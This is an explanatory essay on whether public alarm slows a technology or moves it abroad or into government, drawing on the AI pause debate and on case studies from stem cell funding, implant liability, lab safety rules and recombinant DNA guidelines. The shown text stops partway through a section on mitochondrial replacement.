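# Does public alarm about AI slow its development, or move it into government and abroad?

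## What does it mean to say that public alarm slows or relocates a technology?

Public alarm about a technology is widespread fear of it or moral objection to it, expressed in polls, protests, votes and lawsuits. Governments often respond with restrictions, which are any rules or decisions that make work on the technology harder, such as bans, funding cuts, licence conditions, refused building sites and new liabilities. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and stem cell research have all faced some mixture of alarm and restriction, as artificial intelligence does now.

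Some people think public alarm slows a technology down, meaning that fewer people work on it, with less money, and it arrives later or never. Others think the work moves to a country with weaker rules, into a government, or to private actors whom nobody watches closely. They usually add that the people who take over the work are worse than those who did it before.

### The quarrel over relinquishment

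The modern form of the dispute dates from April 2000, when the magazine Wired published *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried that the products of genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms) might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could grow without further human effort. They also looked easy to make. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities. Joy judged defensive shields about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop, and so proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy cited the unilateral American decision to abandon biological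 weapons as a precedent.

Joy thought this would be hard. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to look inside commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would also have to report on their colleagues.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first worried Joy, agreed with him about the dangers but opposed his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that a field like nanotechnology can't be shut down in one place, because it grows out of a general trend towards smaller devices and many separate projects pursue it for different ends. All of them have an economic incentive to continue, and any nation that stepped aside would be committing "economic suicide". He thought a broad ban would therefore push the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave the expertise with the least stable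 practitioners, such as terrorists.

Later retellings tend to omit that Kurzweil favoured relinquishment "at the right level". He endorsed one guideline under which nanotechnologists would give up only devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another would forbid self-replicating devices to carry their own copying instructions, so that each would have to fetch them from a secure central server. Kurzweil saw his disagreement with Joy as being about how broad the ban should be. The argument that a ban would drive work underground was first made against banning whole fields, and it has much less force against a narrow ban that leaves legitimate researchers plenty of other work.

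Others rejected Joy's proposal on different grounds. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a debate about Joy's essay, Michael Dertouzos of MIT objected that people predict technology too poorly to know what they should give up.

The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle gave a stark version of the relocation claim in a June 2000 interview with the computing magazine Ubiquity. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* reproduces the central passage. Merkle argued that relinquishment works only if everyone complies, because if 99.99 percent of the world does, the remaining 0.01 percent, who by definition ignore such appeals, will be the ones to develop the technology.

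This claim is about who will develop the technology, and it settles very little about when. If only one researcher in ten thousand carried on, there would be far less research. Merkle's conclusion follows only if so few people can complete the work, which depends on the technology. If Joy was right that knowledge alone would suffice, a handful of people might manage it, and Joy's best reason for alarm would also be Merkle's best reason for thinking a ban would fail. If the technology needs factories, rare equipment and thousands of specialists, the remaining 0.01 percent may get nowhere for decades.

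### The same quarrel about AI

In March 2023 more than 1,100 people signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months (Fortune, 2023). If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the moratorium. Kurzweil declined to sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) found the criterion too vague. He also saw a coordination problem, now involving ordinary competitors rather than the terrorists discussed in 2000, because those who agreed to pause might fall far behind the corporations or nations that did not.

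The AI researcher Nora Belrose expanded on the objection in a debate later that year. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would open inside the pausing countries and rent computing hardware abroad to escape detection. The researchers least concerned with safety would take jobs with foreign laboratories, which they could easily do remotely. Governments outside the pause would seek investment and try to take the lead. As they caught up, pressure would build to end the pause abruptly. Belrose also expected safety research to suffer, because it would need official approval and would lack advanced models to study.

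Belrose offered these as predictions and assumed that AI in the countries outside a pause would keep improving at a somewhat reduced pace. So even this case for relocation allows for some slowdown, and rests mainly on the harm Belrose thought would come with it.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made nearly the opposite forecast in May 2023. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023) is about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. Miller complained that forecasters treat its arrival as a matter of technical difficulty and assume that talent and money will keep coming. In Miller's view, job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence could change that by making the field shameful to work in. Researchers used to prestige would leave for computer games or cybersecurity. Investors would shun AI as many already shun tobacco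 and weapons, and a large company might close a tainted AI laboratory to rescue its share price. Chip sellers, banks and law firms would avoid AI companies. Laws restricting AI would follow, and people who already thought the work evil would help enforce them by reporting it.

Miller agreed with the relocation camp that bad actors would always try to evade the law, and that regulation without stigma would not slow AI by much. But stigma can spread beyond the countries where a law applies. If it took hold everywhere, a researcher who moved abroad would meet the same disgust there. Miller's forecast depends on that condition. Miller wrote of a backlash large enough to be a major public concern in both the United States and China. If only one of them turned against AI, stigma there would drive researchers towards the other, starting the exodus Belrose described.

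In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered much of the relocation argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) argued that people tend to dismiss any obstacle, such as a rule, that would not stop every dangerous project. In response, Grace listed valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics seems to have held back, including nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research. Grace also argued that quite different countries had often adopted similar caution without a treaty. Most entries on the list rest on impressions rather than measurement. One of Grace's main examples was germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change.

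Grace also disputed the assumption that rivals will always develop what a cautious party gives up. By 2023 that assumption had become a standard reason not to pause. In TIME, Grace described the fear that if a safer laboratory stops, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, will decide the future. The assumption rests on a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build a weapon. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so holding back only benefits the rival.

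Now suppose that there is a 50 percent chance of destroying everything both players own, whether one or both of them build. Building alone then yields −1 on average, which is the cost of building plus even odds of gaining or losing ten. If neither builds, both get 0. If the rival builds, joining in yields −6 and holding back yields −10. Each player's best move is to copy the other, so mutual restraint can hold. Grace made the numbers up, but they illustrate the underlying disagreement between Belrose and Grace. Whether rivals take over abandoned work depends on how dangerous they believe it is, and a rival who thinks disaster is very unlikely is still in the first game.

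### Slowdown, relocation and the missing comparison

Public alarm slows a technology if worldwide development proceeds more slowly than it would have without the alarm. If one country's laboratories close but worldwide progress continues at the same pace, the technology has not slowed, even though that country has lost an industry.

Relocation means that restricted work continues elsewhere, and it has three possible destinations.

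- **Another country.** When people move work because the rules there are weaker, the practice is called regulatory arbitrage. As Belrose's example of remote jobs suggests, the researchers themselves may stay where they are.
- **A state programme**, which is development that a government funds and directs, openly or in secret. In a milder variant, soft nationalisation, the government gains growing control over private companies without fully owning them.
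- **Private actors under less scrutiny.** These may sit in the same city as the laboratory that closed. Kurzweil's underground belongs here, and so does a small company that no regulator has noticed.

Public alarm can both slow a technology and relocate it, so the useful question is usually how much of each happens. The displacement share is the fraction of the work stopped in one place that reappears in another. A share of zero means that none of the work moves. In a backlash spillover, by contrast, a scandal in one country reduces support for the technology in others, so work declines even where the original restriction never applied.

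Measuring whether alarm slowed or relocated a technology requires a comparison with what would have happened without the alarm, which nobody can observe. A field may stagnate after a public outcry because it was expensive or because the science was hard. Grace's own essay gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though no one was trying to hold it back. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that alarm caused it. Rapid growth doesn't show that alarm had no effect, either. Miller's benchmark was what expert forecasters already expected, so AI could advance every year and still count as slowed.

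Relocation is just as easy to misread. In an invented case, country A bans a line of research and loses 20 laboratories, while the number in country B rises from 10 to 30. If B would have reached 25 without the ban, only five of its new laboratories can count as displaced, even though B gained as many as A lost. The displacement share is then five out of 20, or a quarter.

Both camps can cite the same history because they compare it with different baselines. In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, Gerald Monroe took nuclear weapons as proof that a pause was impossible, since many countries had built them. David Manheim drew the opposite lesson, because fewer countries had built them than would have without international cooperation. Manheim's comparison is the right one for judging the effect of a restriction, rather than Monroe's baseline of no country building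 them, but it is much harder to establish.

### A simple accounting

A short formula helps to show how the pieces combine. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its terms for AI. Set the world's total effort on a technology, before the alarm, at 1. Then

remaining effort = 1 − s·c·(1 − d·e)

Here s is the share of world effort that the restriction covers, and c is the fraction of that share that is cut, so s·c is the share of world effort that stops. The displacement share is d, and e is the productivity of displaced work relative to before the move, which is below 1 if people in the new place lack equipment or colleagues and above 1 if they have more money or fewer rules. The product d·e is the fraction of the loss that work in the new place replaces.

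Suppose the restriction covers 60 percent of world effort (s = 0.6) and halves that share (c = 0.5), for a direct cut of 30 percent. If 40 percent of the stopped work reappears elsewhere (d = 0.4) at 70 percent of its former productivity (e = 0.7), the relocated work offsets 28 percent of the loss. The net cut is 0.3 × 0.72, or 21.6 percent, so most of the slowdown remains despite the relocation.

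Changing two of the numbers makes total effort rise instead of fall. If 90 percent of the work moves (d = 0.9) and becomes 20 percent more productive (e = 1.2), then d·e is 1.08, and total effort rises by 2.4 percent.

Relocation increases total effort only if d·e exceeds 1. Since d cannot exceed 1, the displaced work must become more productive than it was before. Without that gain, even heavy relocation can at most cancel the effect of a restriction. Anyone arguing that alarm speeds up a technology must therefore show that the new hosts do the work better, or that alarm has provoked rivals into adding effort of their own, which the formula doesn't include. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to add such effort.

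The 21.6 percent fall is in effort, which is not the same as pace. If progress were strictly proportional to effort, the fall would stretch a ten-year project to about twelve years and nine months, but real projects are rarely that regular. Closing one of several laboratories that duplicate one another's work may cause almost no delay, whereas closing the only laboratory able to perform a necessary step may delay a project by years.

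How large a slowdown looks also depends on when it is measured. During a pause in training large AI models, chips would keep getting faster. Alexander describes the worry that companies would use the better hardware as soon as the pause ended, and progress would jump. This is known as compute overhang, compute being the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The slowdown would look large in the middle of such a pause, but there might be little of it left a year or two after the pause ended. A permanent pause would not end in such a jump, and Matthew Barnett pointed out in the same debate that some supposedly temporary moratoria had become permanent, including the one on nuclear tests above ground.

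## How does public alarm reach a laboratory?

Public alarm can slow or move a technology only by changing someone's decisions. A legislature may refuse to fund the work. Regulators or universities may require licences and impose safety rules. Injured people may sue, which makes insurance more expensive and suppliers nervous. Customers may buy something else, and investors may withdraw their money. Researchers may also drop a subject before anyone tells them to, to avoid a fight.

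Economists who study how to encourage research distinguish "push" policies such as grants, which lower its cost, from "pull" policies such as patents, which raise the reward for success. In *How to Impede Technological Progress*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews policies that do the opposite. Withdrawing grants or adding safety requirements raises the cost of research, while lawsuits, taxes and shrinking markets lower the reward. Clancy found stronger effects from lowering the reward, though this may be because the cost-raising policies in the review were mild.

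Most of this evidence concerns what happens after a rule is made. Comparing laboratories before and after a new rule can show what the rule did, but not whether public alarm produced it. The link between alarm and regulation is fairly clear for American stem cell research, because President George W. Bush, who restricted its federal funding in 2001, shared a widespread moral objection to destroying embryos. In other cases, a rule may follow an accident that might have led officials to act even without a public outcry.

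### Safety rules after a death

On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring a highly flammable liquid when the plunger came out of the syringe. Sangji, who was not wearing a protective coat, died of burns 18 days later. Prosecutors charged the university's governing board and the professor who ran the laboratory, in the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory. The accident cost the university system more than $24.5 million, according to *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026). UCLA increased its safety inspections from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012. A legal settlement that year extended stricter practices to every campus in the system.

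Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, used the episode to test scientists' common complaint that safety rules hinder research. They followed 592 chemistry laboratories across the University of California from 2004 to 2017. In 512 of them, researchers handled chemicals or biological material. The other 80 did theory and computing, which the new rules hardly affected. If the rules were a serious burden, the experimental laboratories should have fallen behind the computing ones. Their output did fall by 0.28 papers a year relative to the computing laboratories, or about 3 percent, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier research had found that unexpectedly losing laboratory equipment reduced publications by about 15 percent.

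The effect was clearer in the most dangerous work. Galasso and colleagues identified the chemicals mentioned in each paper from 42 experimental laboratories at UCLA. The eight laboratories that had relied most on dangerous substances published about 1.2 fewer papers a year on them, relative to the other 34. Most of that fall involved flammable chemicals. Chemists also became warier of dangerous compounds that nobody at UCLA had used before. The eight laboratories' total output did not fall detectably, so they seem to have written papers on safer substances instead. After 2015 their use of flammable chemicals recovered.

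Eight laboratories is a small sample. The study also cannot separate the effect of the new rules from fear of an accident or a prosecution, since safety officers remembered many heads of laboratories as "terrified". But even together, the rules and the fear changed what chemists worked on more than how much they published. The same people replaced the stopped work with other work in the same buildings, which is easy to miss when looking only for work that ended or moved abroad.

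Little of this was public alarm about chemistry. The press covered Sangji's death widely, but chemists were the most frightened. The university wrote its rules to let research continue safely, so the result is a poor guide to restrictions intended to stop research.

### Lawsuits and the five-cent component

Liability had a much larger effect on medical implants, including many that had harmed nobody. Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 it went bankrupt after many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars.

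Makers of silicone breast implants and their suppliers faced similar litigation. DuPont and several other large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined American patents from 1985 to 1995, excluding those for jaw and breast implants. After 1990, patenting of other implants, such as replacement hips and heart valves, fell by 36 percent relative to other medical devices.

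The damage fell mainly on American firms, because foreign ones could more easily buy from suppliers with little exposure to American courts. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in patenting by applicants from outside the United States in British, French and German records. This is evidence against the work having moved abroad, since foreign firms that had taken it over would probably have patented more.

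In August 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shields suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant and their material was not defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting was back in line with patenting of other devices. It did not overshoot, as it might have if inventors had been saving up their ideas, so Galasso and Luo regard the missing inventions as lost rather than delayed. The law may not fully explain the recovery, because implant makers had also looked for substitute materials and offered suppliers better protection against lawsuits.

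Two earlier studies, one by Galasso and Luo themselves, found that higher liability went with more innovation on average, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to design safer products. Implants were unusual because the richest suppliers earned almost nothing from them and could leave the market with little loss. Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers to AI and robotics companies might also leave. But a chip maker that earns most of its revenue from AI would lose far more by leaving than DuPont did.

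Lawsuits are one way people express alarm, so the link to alarm is closer in the DuPont case than at UCLA. But the alarm need not be widespread. The 651 suits against DuPont came from 1,605 patients and spouses, and DuPont's managers had to worry about the legal bills whatever anyone else thought.

### Customers and investors

Fear can change research even when the law stays the same. In October 2009 a medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans, which combine many X-rays into detailed images. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, treated the heavy news coverage as a sudden rise in fear of such scans. The number of high-radiation procedures fell sharply, but hospitals and clinics became more likely to replace or upgrade their scanners. Patents on ways to limit or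 monitor radiation more than doubled relative to patents on other features of such devices, and manufacturers introduced more new products.

This case concerns the effect of alarm itself, which increased innovation. Galasso and Luo model when to expect this. In their model, fear moves demand from riskier products to safer ones. If it is scientifically possible to make products much safer, the new work outweighs the work that companies abandon. If products are already about as safe as they can be, total innovation falls. The argument applies to people who would accept a safer version. A safer scanner may satisfy a patient worried about radiation, but no redesign will satisfy someone who objects to a technology existing at all.

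The evidence on investors is harder to interpret. Gene therapy treats disease by inserting genetic material into a patient's cells. In 1999 a patient died in a trial, and some children whom doctors had thought cured later developed cancer. In *Progress and setbacks*, Kapoor and Klueter (2020) compared gene therapy patents in 2003–2005 with those of the previous five years. Their estimates, which allow for each organisation's earlier patenting, imply that patenting fell by about 23 percent at established drug companies and 29 percent at younger biotechnology firms, but rose by about 15 percent at universities and other public research bodies. Publicly listed companies cut back more than privately financed ones, and the decline was steeper in countries where capital moves easily.

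This fits the idea that nervous shareholders can drive a company out of a field while publicly funded researchers carry on. But the death and the cancers were also evidence that the therapy was not yet safe, so investors had good reason to sell whatever the public thought. Kapoor and Klueter measured the response to technical setbacks, and public alarm may have added little to it.

### Researchers who censor themselves

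In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. Four funded studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That autumn a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on the list, and cancelled none.

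The researchers changed their behaviour anyway. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of them and sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51 percent said they now removed potentially provocative words, such as "gay" and "needle-exchange", from their grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. Seven percent had recast studies to make them less sensitive, for example by avoiding stigmatised groups, and 17 percent had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left academic research and one who left the country. About a tenth reported feeling pride at being on the list without the anxiety and anger that others felt alongside it.

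These are self-reports with no comparison group, and half of those invited did not reply. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* also reports that once researchers remove the telltale words, it is hard to tell what happened to the research itself. Much of it probably continued in the same places under blander titles that made it less visible.

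Geoffrey Miller's forecast that stigma would drive people out of AI depends on this kind of pressure. Kempner found a great deal of caution among researchers but few departures. All but eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again, and in interviews researchers said that only federal grants could support projects as large as theirs. Miller was describing disgust across a whole society, whereas these researchers faced objections from some members of Congress and a lobbying group. The study shows that organised critics can change research plans, but it does not show that mass alarm does, because Kempner did not measure whether the wider public shared the objections.

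### Why the leaders lose least

Clancy noticed that restrictions tend to drive out marginal performers and leave the leaders largely intact. Scientists at top American universities recovered most strongly from the stem cell restrictions, and after wartime secrecy orders on patents, only small and new firms turned away from the affected fields. When cheap generics take over a market, a typical drug company sharply cuts its early research there, but Clancy reports no detectable cut among companies that have recently introduced the most drugs in that field. Among implant makers, patenting fell at firms of every size, by roughly 18 to 38 percent, though Galasso and Luo found a smaller fall at the six largest patent holders.

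Getting round a restriction often costs a large organisation about as much as a small one. Either may need a separate laboratory, or a contract that protects a nervous supplier from lawsuits, and a rich organisation can more easily afford these. A well-funded AI project would therefore probably survive a general rise in costs, and might gain staff and customers as smaller rivals gave up.

Size and wealth do not always protect research. Galasso and colleagues found no sign that tighter safety rules did more harm at smaller universities. In gene therapy, listed companies held more of the patents than privately financed ones but retreated further. Wealth protects a project from extra costs only while its investors keep paying. The restrictions in these studies also did not single out the leaders, whereas the 2023 letter on AI asked for a halt only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

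In the implant study, Galasso and Luo found that the fall was smallest among patents of middling value, as measured by later citations, and larger among both the least and the most cited. Some of the lost inventions were therefore probably important. This gives some reason to doubt that losing the weaker performers delays a technology only slightly, as it might if the leaders made most of the important advances.

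### Why restrictions are hard to keep

Clancy also suggests a political reason why strong restrictions are uncommon. A restriction burdens a few companies or laboratories heavily and spreads its benefits thinly over everybody else. Those few can organise easily and have a strong reason to lobby, while each member of the public has little reason to act. A restriction that worked very well would provoke even fiercer opposition. If this is right, some studies find small effects partly because the restrictions that survive long enough to be studied tend to be the weaker ones.

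Implant makers lobbied successfully for the 1998 law, but it came eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy. Opponents in Congress blocked product liability bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Bill Clinton vetoed another in 1996. Patients, however, could each sue without having to persuade a legislature. A well-funded AI project should likewise find it easier to weaken a bill than to prevent lawsuits, and its suppliers or investors may leave long before its lobbying succeeds.

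## Do funding bans and licences have different effects?

A government that shares the public's alarm about a line of research can refuse to fund it but let others do so, permit it under stated conditions, or make it a crime. Biologists have worked under all three policies since the 1970s, sometimes with different policies for the same research in different countries.

### The American limit on stem cell money

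In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining the cells destroyed the embryo, and since the mid-1990s Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company, Geron. The ban did not prevent the discovery, but it meant that a company paid for the work instead of the government.

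President Bush's compromise policy of August 2001 let federal grants pay for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. A line is a stock of dividing cells descended from one embryo. States, companies and donors could still fund work on new lines, but a scientist who also held federal grants had to do that work in a separate laboratory. The policy released the first federal money the field had received, because the Clinton administration had invited applications but made no awards. Scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the permitted lines, making those lines poor candidates for treatments.

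In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers on these cells each year up to 2007, as a sign of who was building on the work. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that also dates from 1998 and that nobody tried to restrict. American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields, so the gap between American and foreign citations to the RNA papers showed how much it would probably have lost in stem cells anyway.

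Before 2001, American citations to the stem cell papers were about 80 percent of this baseline, as Clancy reads the results, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no gap. They fell to 40 percent by 2003 and rose to roughly 66 to 74 percent in 2004 and 2006. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Clancy dates the recovery to about 2004, when output was near its earlier level, while Furman and colleagues date it to 2007, when American scientists caught up with foreign ones.

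The timing of the fall casts doubt on whether the rule caused it. American citations had already dropped by half in 2001. Bush announced the policy in August of that year, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so most of the year's papers came from work begun before the announcement. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration held up pending applications, and accept that this may have discouraged researchers more than the policy did. But that explanation requires the country's output to have halved within a year of the election, which is remarkably quick.

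Researchers at the 25 leading universities recovered almost fully after 2003, while those elsewhere were still behind in 2007. This fits Clancy's point that leaders lose least. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and then held steady. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic stem cell work separate from anything federally funded.

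### How much of the work went abroad?

American output can fall relative to foreign output because Americans do less or because foreigners do more. The figures from Furman and colleagues cannot distinguish these causes, so they do not show how much output the world lost.

The American deficit disappears over a longer period. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The American share was 34 percent, the same as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem cell research. The paper also found an early lag, but the field was tiny then, with 42 papers worldwide in its first five years.

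The two studies also count different things. Many scientists cite a founding paper without handling the cells. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, read 1,392 papers from a search and found that only 132 had used or derived human embryonic stem cells. In this group, American scientists were publishing significantly less than foreign ones after 2002, though new American institutions kept entering the field at a similar rate. Only 14 percent of the 132 papers involved lines ineligible for federal money. The permitted lines were good enough for most experiments scientists were then doing.

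The exception was the creation of new stem cell lines, which federal grants could not support. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of this work fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005. Britain and China each gained about 17 percentage points and South Korea about eight. The American share of research on turning the cells into specialised tissue rose from 25 to 32 percent. Only 94 of the papers in the study concerned new lines, so a few laboratories could account for these changes. The American share of work on new lines was 24 percent for the whole period to 2008, which implies that it recovered after 2005. Still, this is the best evidence of relocation in the stem cell case, because the American share fell in the activity that the government had refused to fund.

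Some of the foreign gain was new work that the American policy encouraged, rather than work displaced from America. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field described American reluctance as their chance to make a mark. Few Americans seem to have left. The addresses on published papers show only a brief rise in moves abroad in 2003, too small to distinguish from chance. However, a survey by Aaron Levine of Princeton, quoted in California Stem Cell Report (2006), found that stem cell scientists were more likely than researchers in less contentious fields to have had recent job offers, particularly from abroad.

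More of the relocation took place inside the United States. In November 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. Lawsuits delayed that money, and the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005, so state funding cannot explain a recovery that began in 2004. State funding did affect where later work took place. Vakili and colleagues found that publications in states with and without such funds followed similar paths until about 2007, then rose in the states that had paid early and fell in those that never paid. California came to produce 30 percent of American papers in the field.

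President Obama lifted the federal limit in March 2009, but California's agency remained. It also awards grants for gene therapy, according to *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026). The federal argument revived in January, when the NIH (2026) asked for public comment on whether newer methods, such as reprogramming adult cells, could replace the use of embryonic stem cells. An accompanying NIH notice paused new submissions to its registry of embryonic lines.

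Publication shares in countries that constrained the research itself look quite different from those in the United States. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where law or prevailing custom constrained the work. Together they published 11 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 25 to 28 percent of papers in the comparison fields. Britain, which allows the work under licence, published 8 percent of the stem cell papers and 6 percent in the comparison fields. The classification is debatable, since Moon and Cho count Japan as permissive, and national shares don't measure the world total. But the gap is large and covers more than a decade. Scientists who lost only their federal grants could look for another funder, but that would not have helped a German scientist, because the law forbade creating new lines.

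### Did American companies suffer more than universities?

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, argue that counting papers doesn't capture the damage. They tracked companies' projects to test cell therapies, which are treatments made of living cells, in clinical or preclinical trials. American companies started 26 of these projects in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while foreign companies went from 5 to 24. Of the projects begun in 2001–2003, 92 percent of the American ones failed, compared with 85 percent of the foreign ones. Before 2001, the American failure rate had been slightly lower than the foreign one. Huang and Jong conclude that cutting public research deprived companies of ideas and expertise and deterred their partners.

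If they are right, American companies lost several years in a young industry, even though university scientists found other money. But the evidence is thin. The failure rates for 2001–2003 come from 52 American and 27 foreign projects, and only four in each group survived. The number of American projects peaked in the year after Bush's announcement, and more than a third of them used the patient's own cells, which the policy did not restrict. By 2006 American companies were again starting more projects than foreign ones, and Huang and Jong found no lasting effect on American failure rates. A temporary setback is plausible, but the data don't show foreign companies taking over projects that American ones had dropped.

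### Recombinant DNA and rules that scientists could meet

Thirty years earlier the American government had used research grants for almost the opposite purpose, to let alarming work continue. Recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms, became practical to make in 1973, and the scientists making it were the first to worry about it publicly. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows laboratories observed it.

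In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume behind safeguards that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, chiefly weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines for every institution that took its money. Companies could ignore them, though many promised to comply.

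Much of the public alarm came afterwards. In the summer of 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's planned laboratory for moderately hazardous experiments. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, later extended it, and appointed a review board of ordinary residents. After months of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead with some extra precautions. The council wrote these into a local law in February 1977.

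A few scientists did move. Tom Maniatis took his gene-cloning work from Harvard to Cold Spring Harbor, in New York State, and then to California. In 1978 another Harvard biologist, Walter Gilbert, took a team to Porton Down, a British government centre for research on dangerous microbes, to try to clone the human insulin gene. The team went abroad to comply with the American guidelines rather than avoid them, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for human genes and it had no such laboratory available at home. The attempt failed. By the time the team returned, the young company Genentech and its academic partners had made human insulin in bacteria using chemically synthesised DNA, for which the guidelines did not require such containment. The rules thus helped a private company, but mainly because they favoured its method.

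Companies did not flee either. Biogen, which Gilbert helped to found, began in Geneva in 1978, but that is weak evidence of flight because several of its founders worked in Europe. In the early 1980s it opened a laboratory in Cambridge, where it was subject to the city's own law. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

The delay was about seven months for most of the postponed experiments and a few years for some work on human genes, until the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979. Nobody has measured the delay against a comparison field, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. It was probably small, because a laboratory could satisfy the rules by buying equipment and using weakened bacteria. Under Bush, by contrast, new stem cell lines were ineligible for federal funding whatever precautions scientists took, because the objection was to destroying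 the embryo.

### Embryo research under a British licence

Britain's approach shows that a licence can also work where many people object to the research itself. After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee recommended letting licensed scientists study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Opponents came close to a complete ban in 1985, when the House of Commons backed Enoch Powell's bill against embryo research by 238 to 66 at an early stage. The bill failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. Parliament adopted Warnock's scheme in 1990. Since 1991 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed each research project, and embryo research without a licence is a crime.

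The US federal government at the time would not fund embryo research, but privately funded research was legal in most states, and no national body licensed it. British embryologists could therefore use public money but worked under closer supervision than Americans with private funders.

The British licensing system surely slows research compared with having no rules, since every project needs an application and an inspection. But in 1985 the likely alternative was a ban, so licensing let scientists continue research that Parliament might otherwise have stopped. Stem cell scientists benefited in 2001, when Parliament allowed research for more purposes.

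### Mitochondrial replacement in Newcastle and Mexico

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors remove the chromosomes from a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and put in the parents' chromosomes. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

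In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told clinics they needed its permission to use techniques of this kind. Two doctors then in New York, John Zhang and James Grifo, worked with a hospital in Guangzhou, China, and in 2003 the team reported a pregnancy in which none of the fetuses survived. The Chinese authorities soon barred the technique there.

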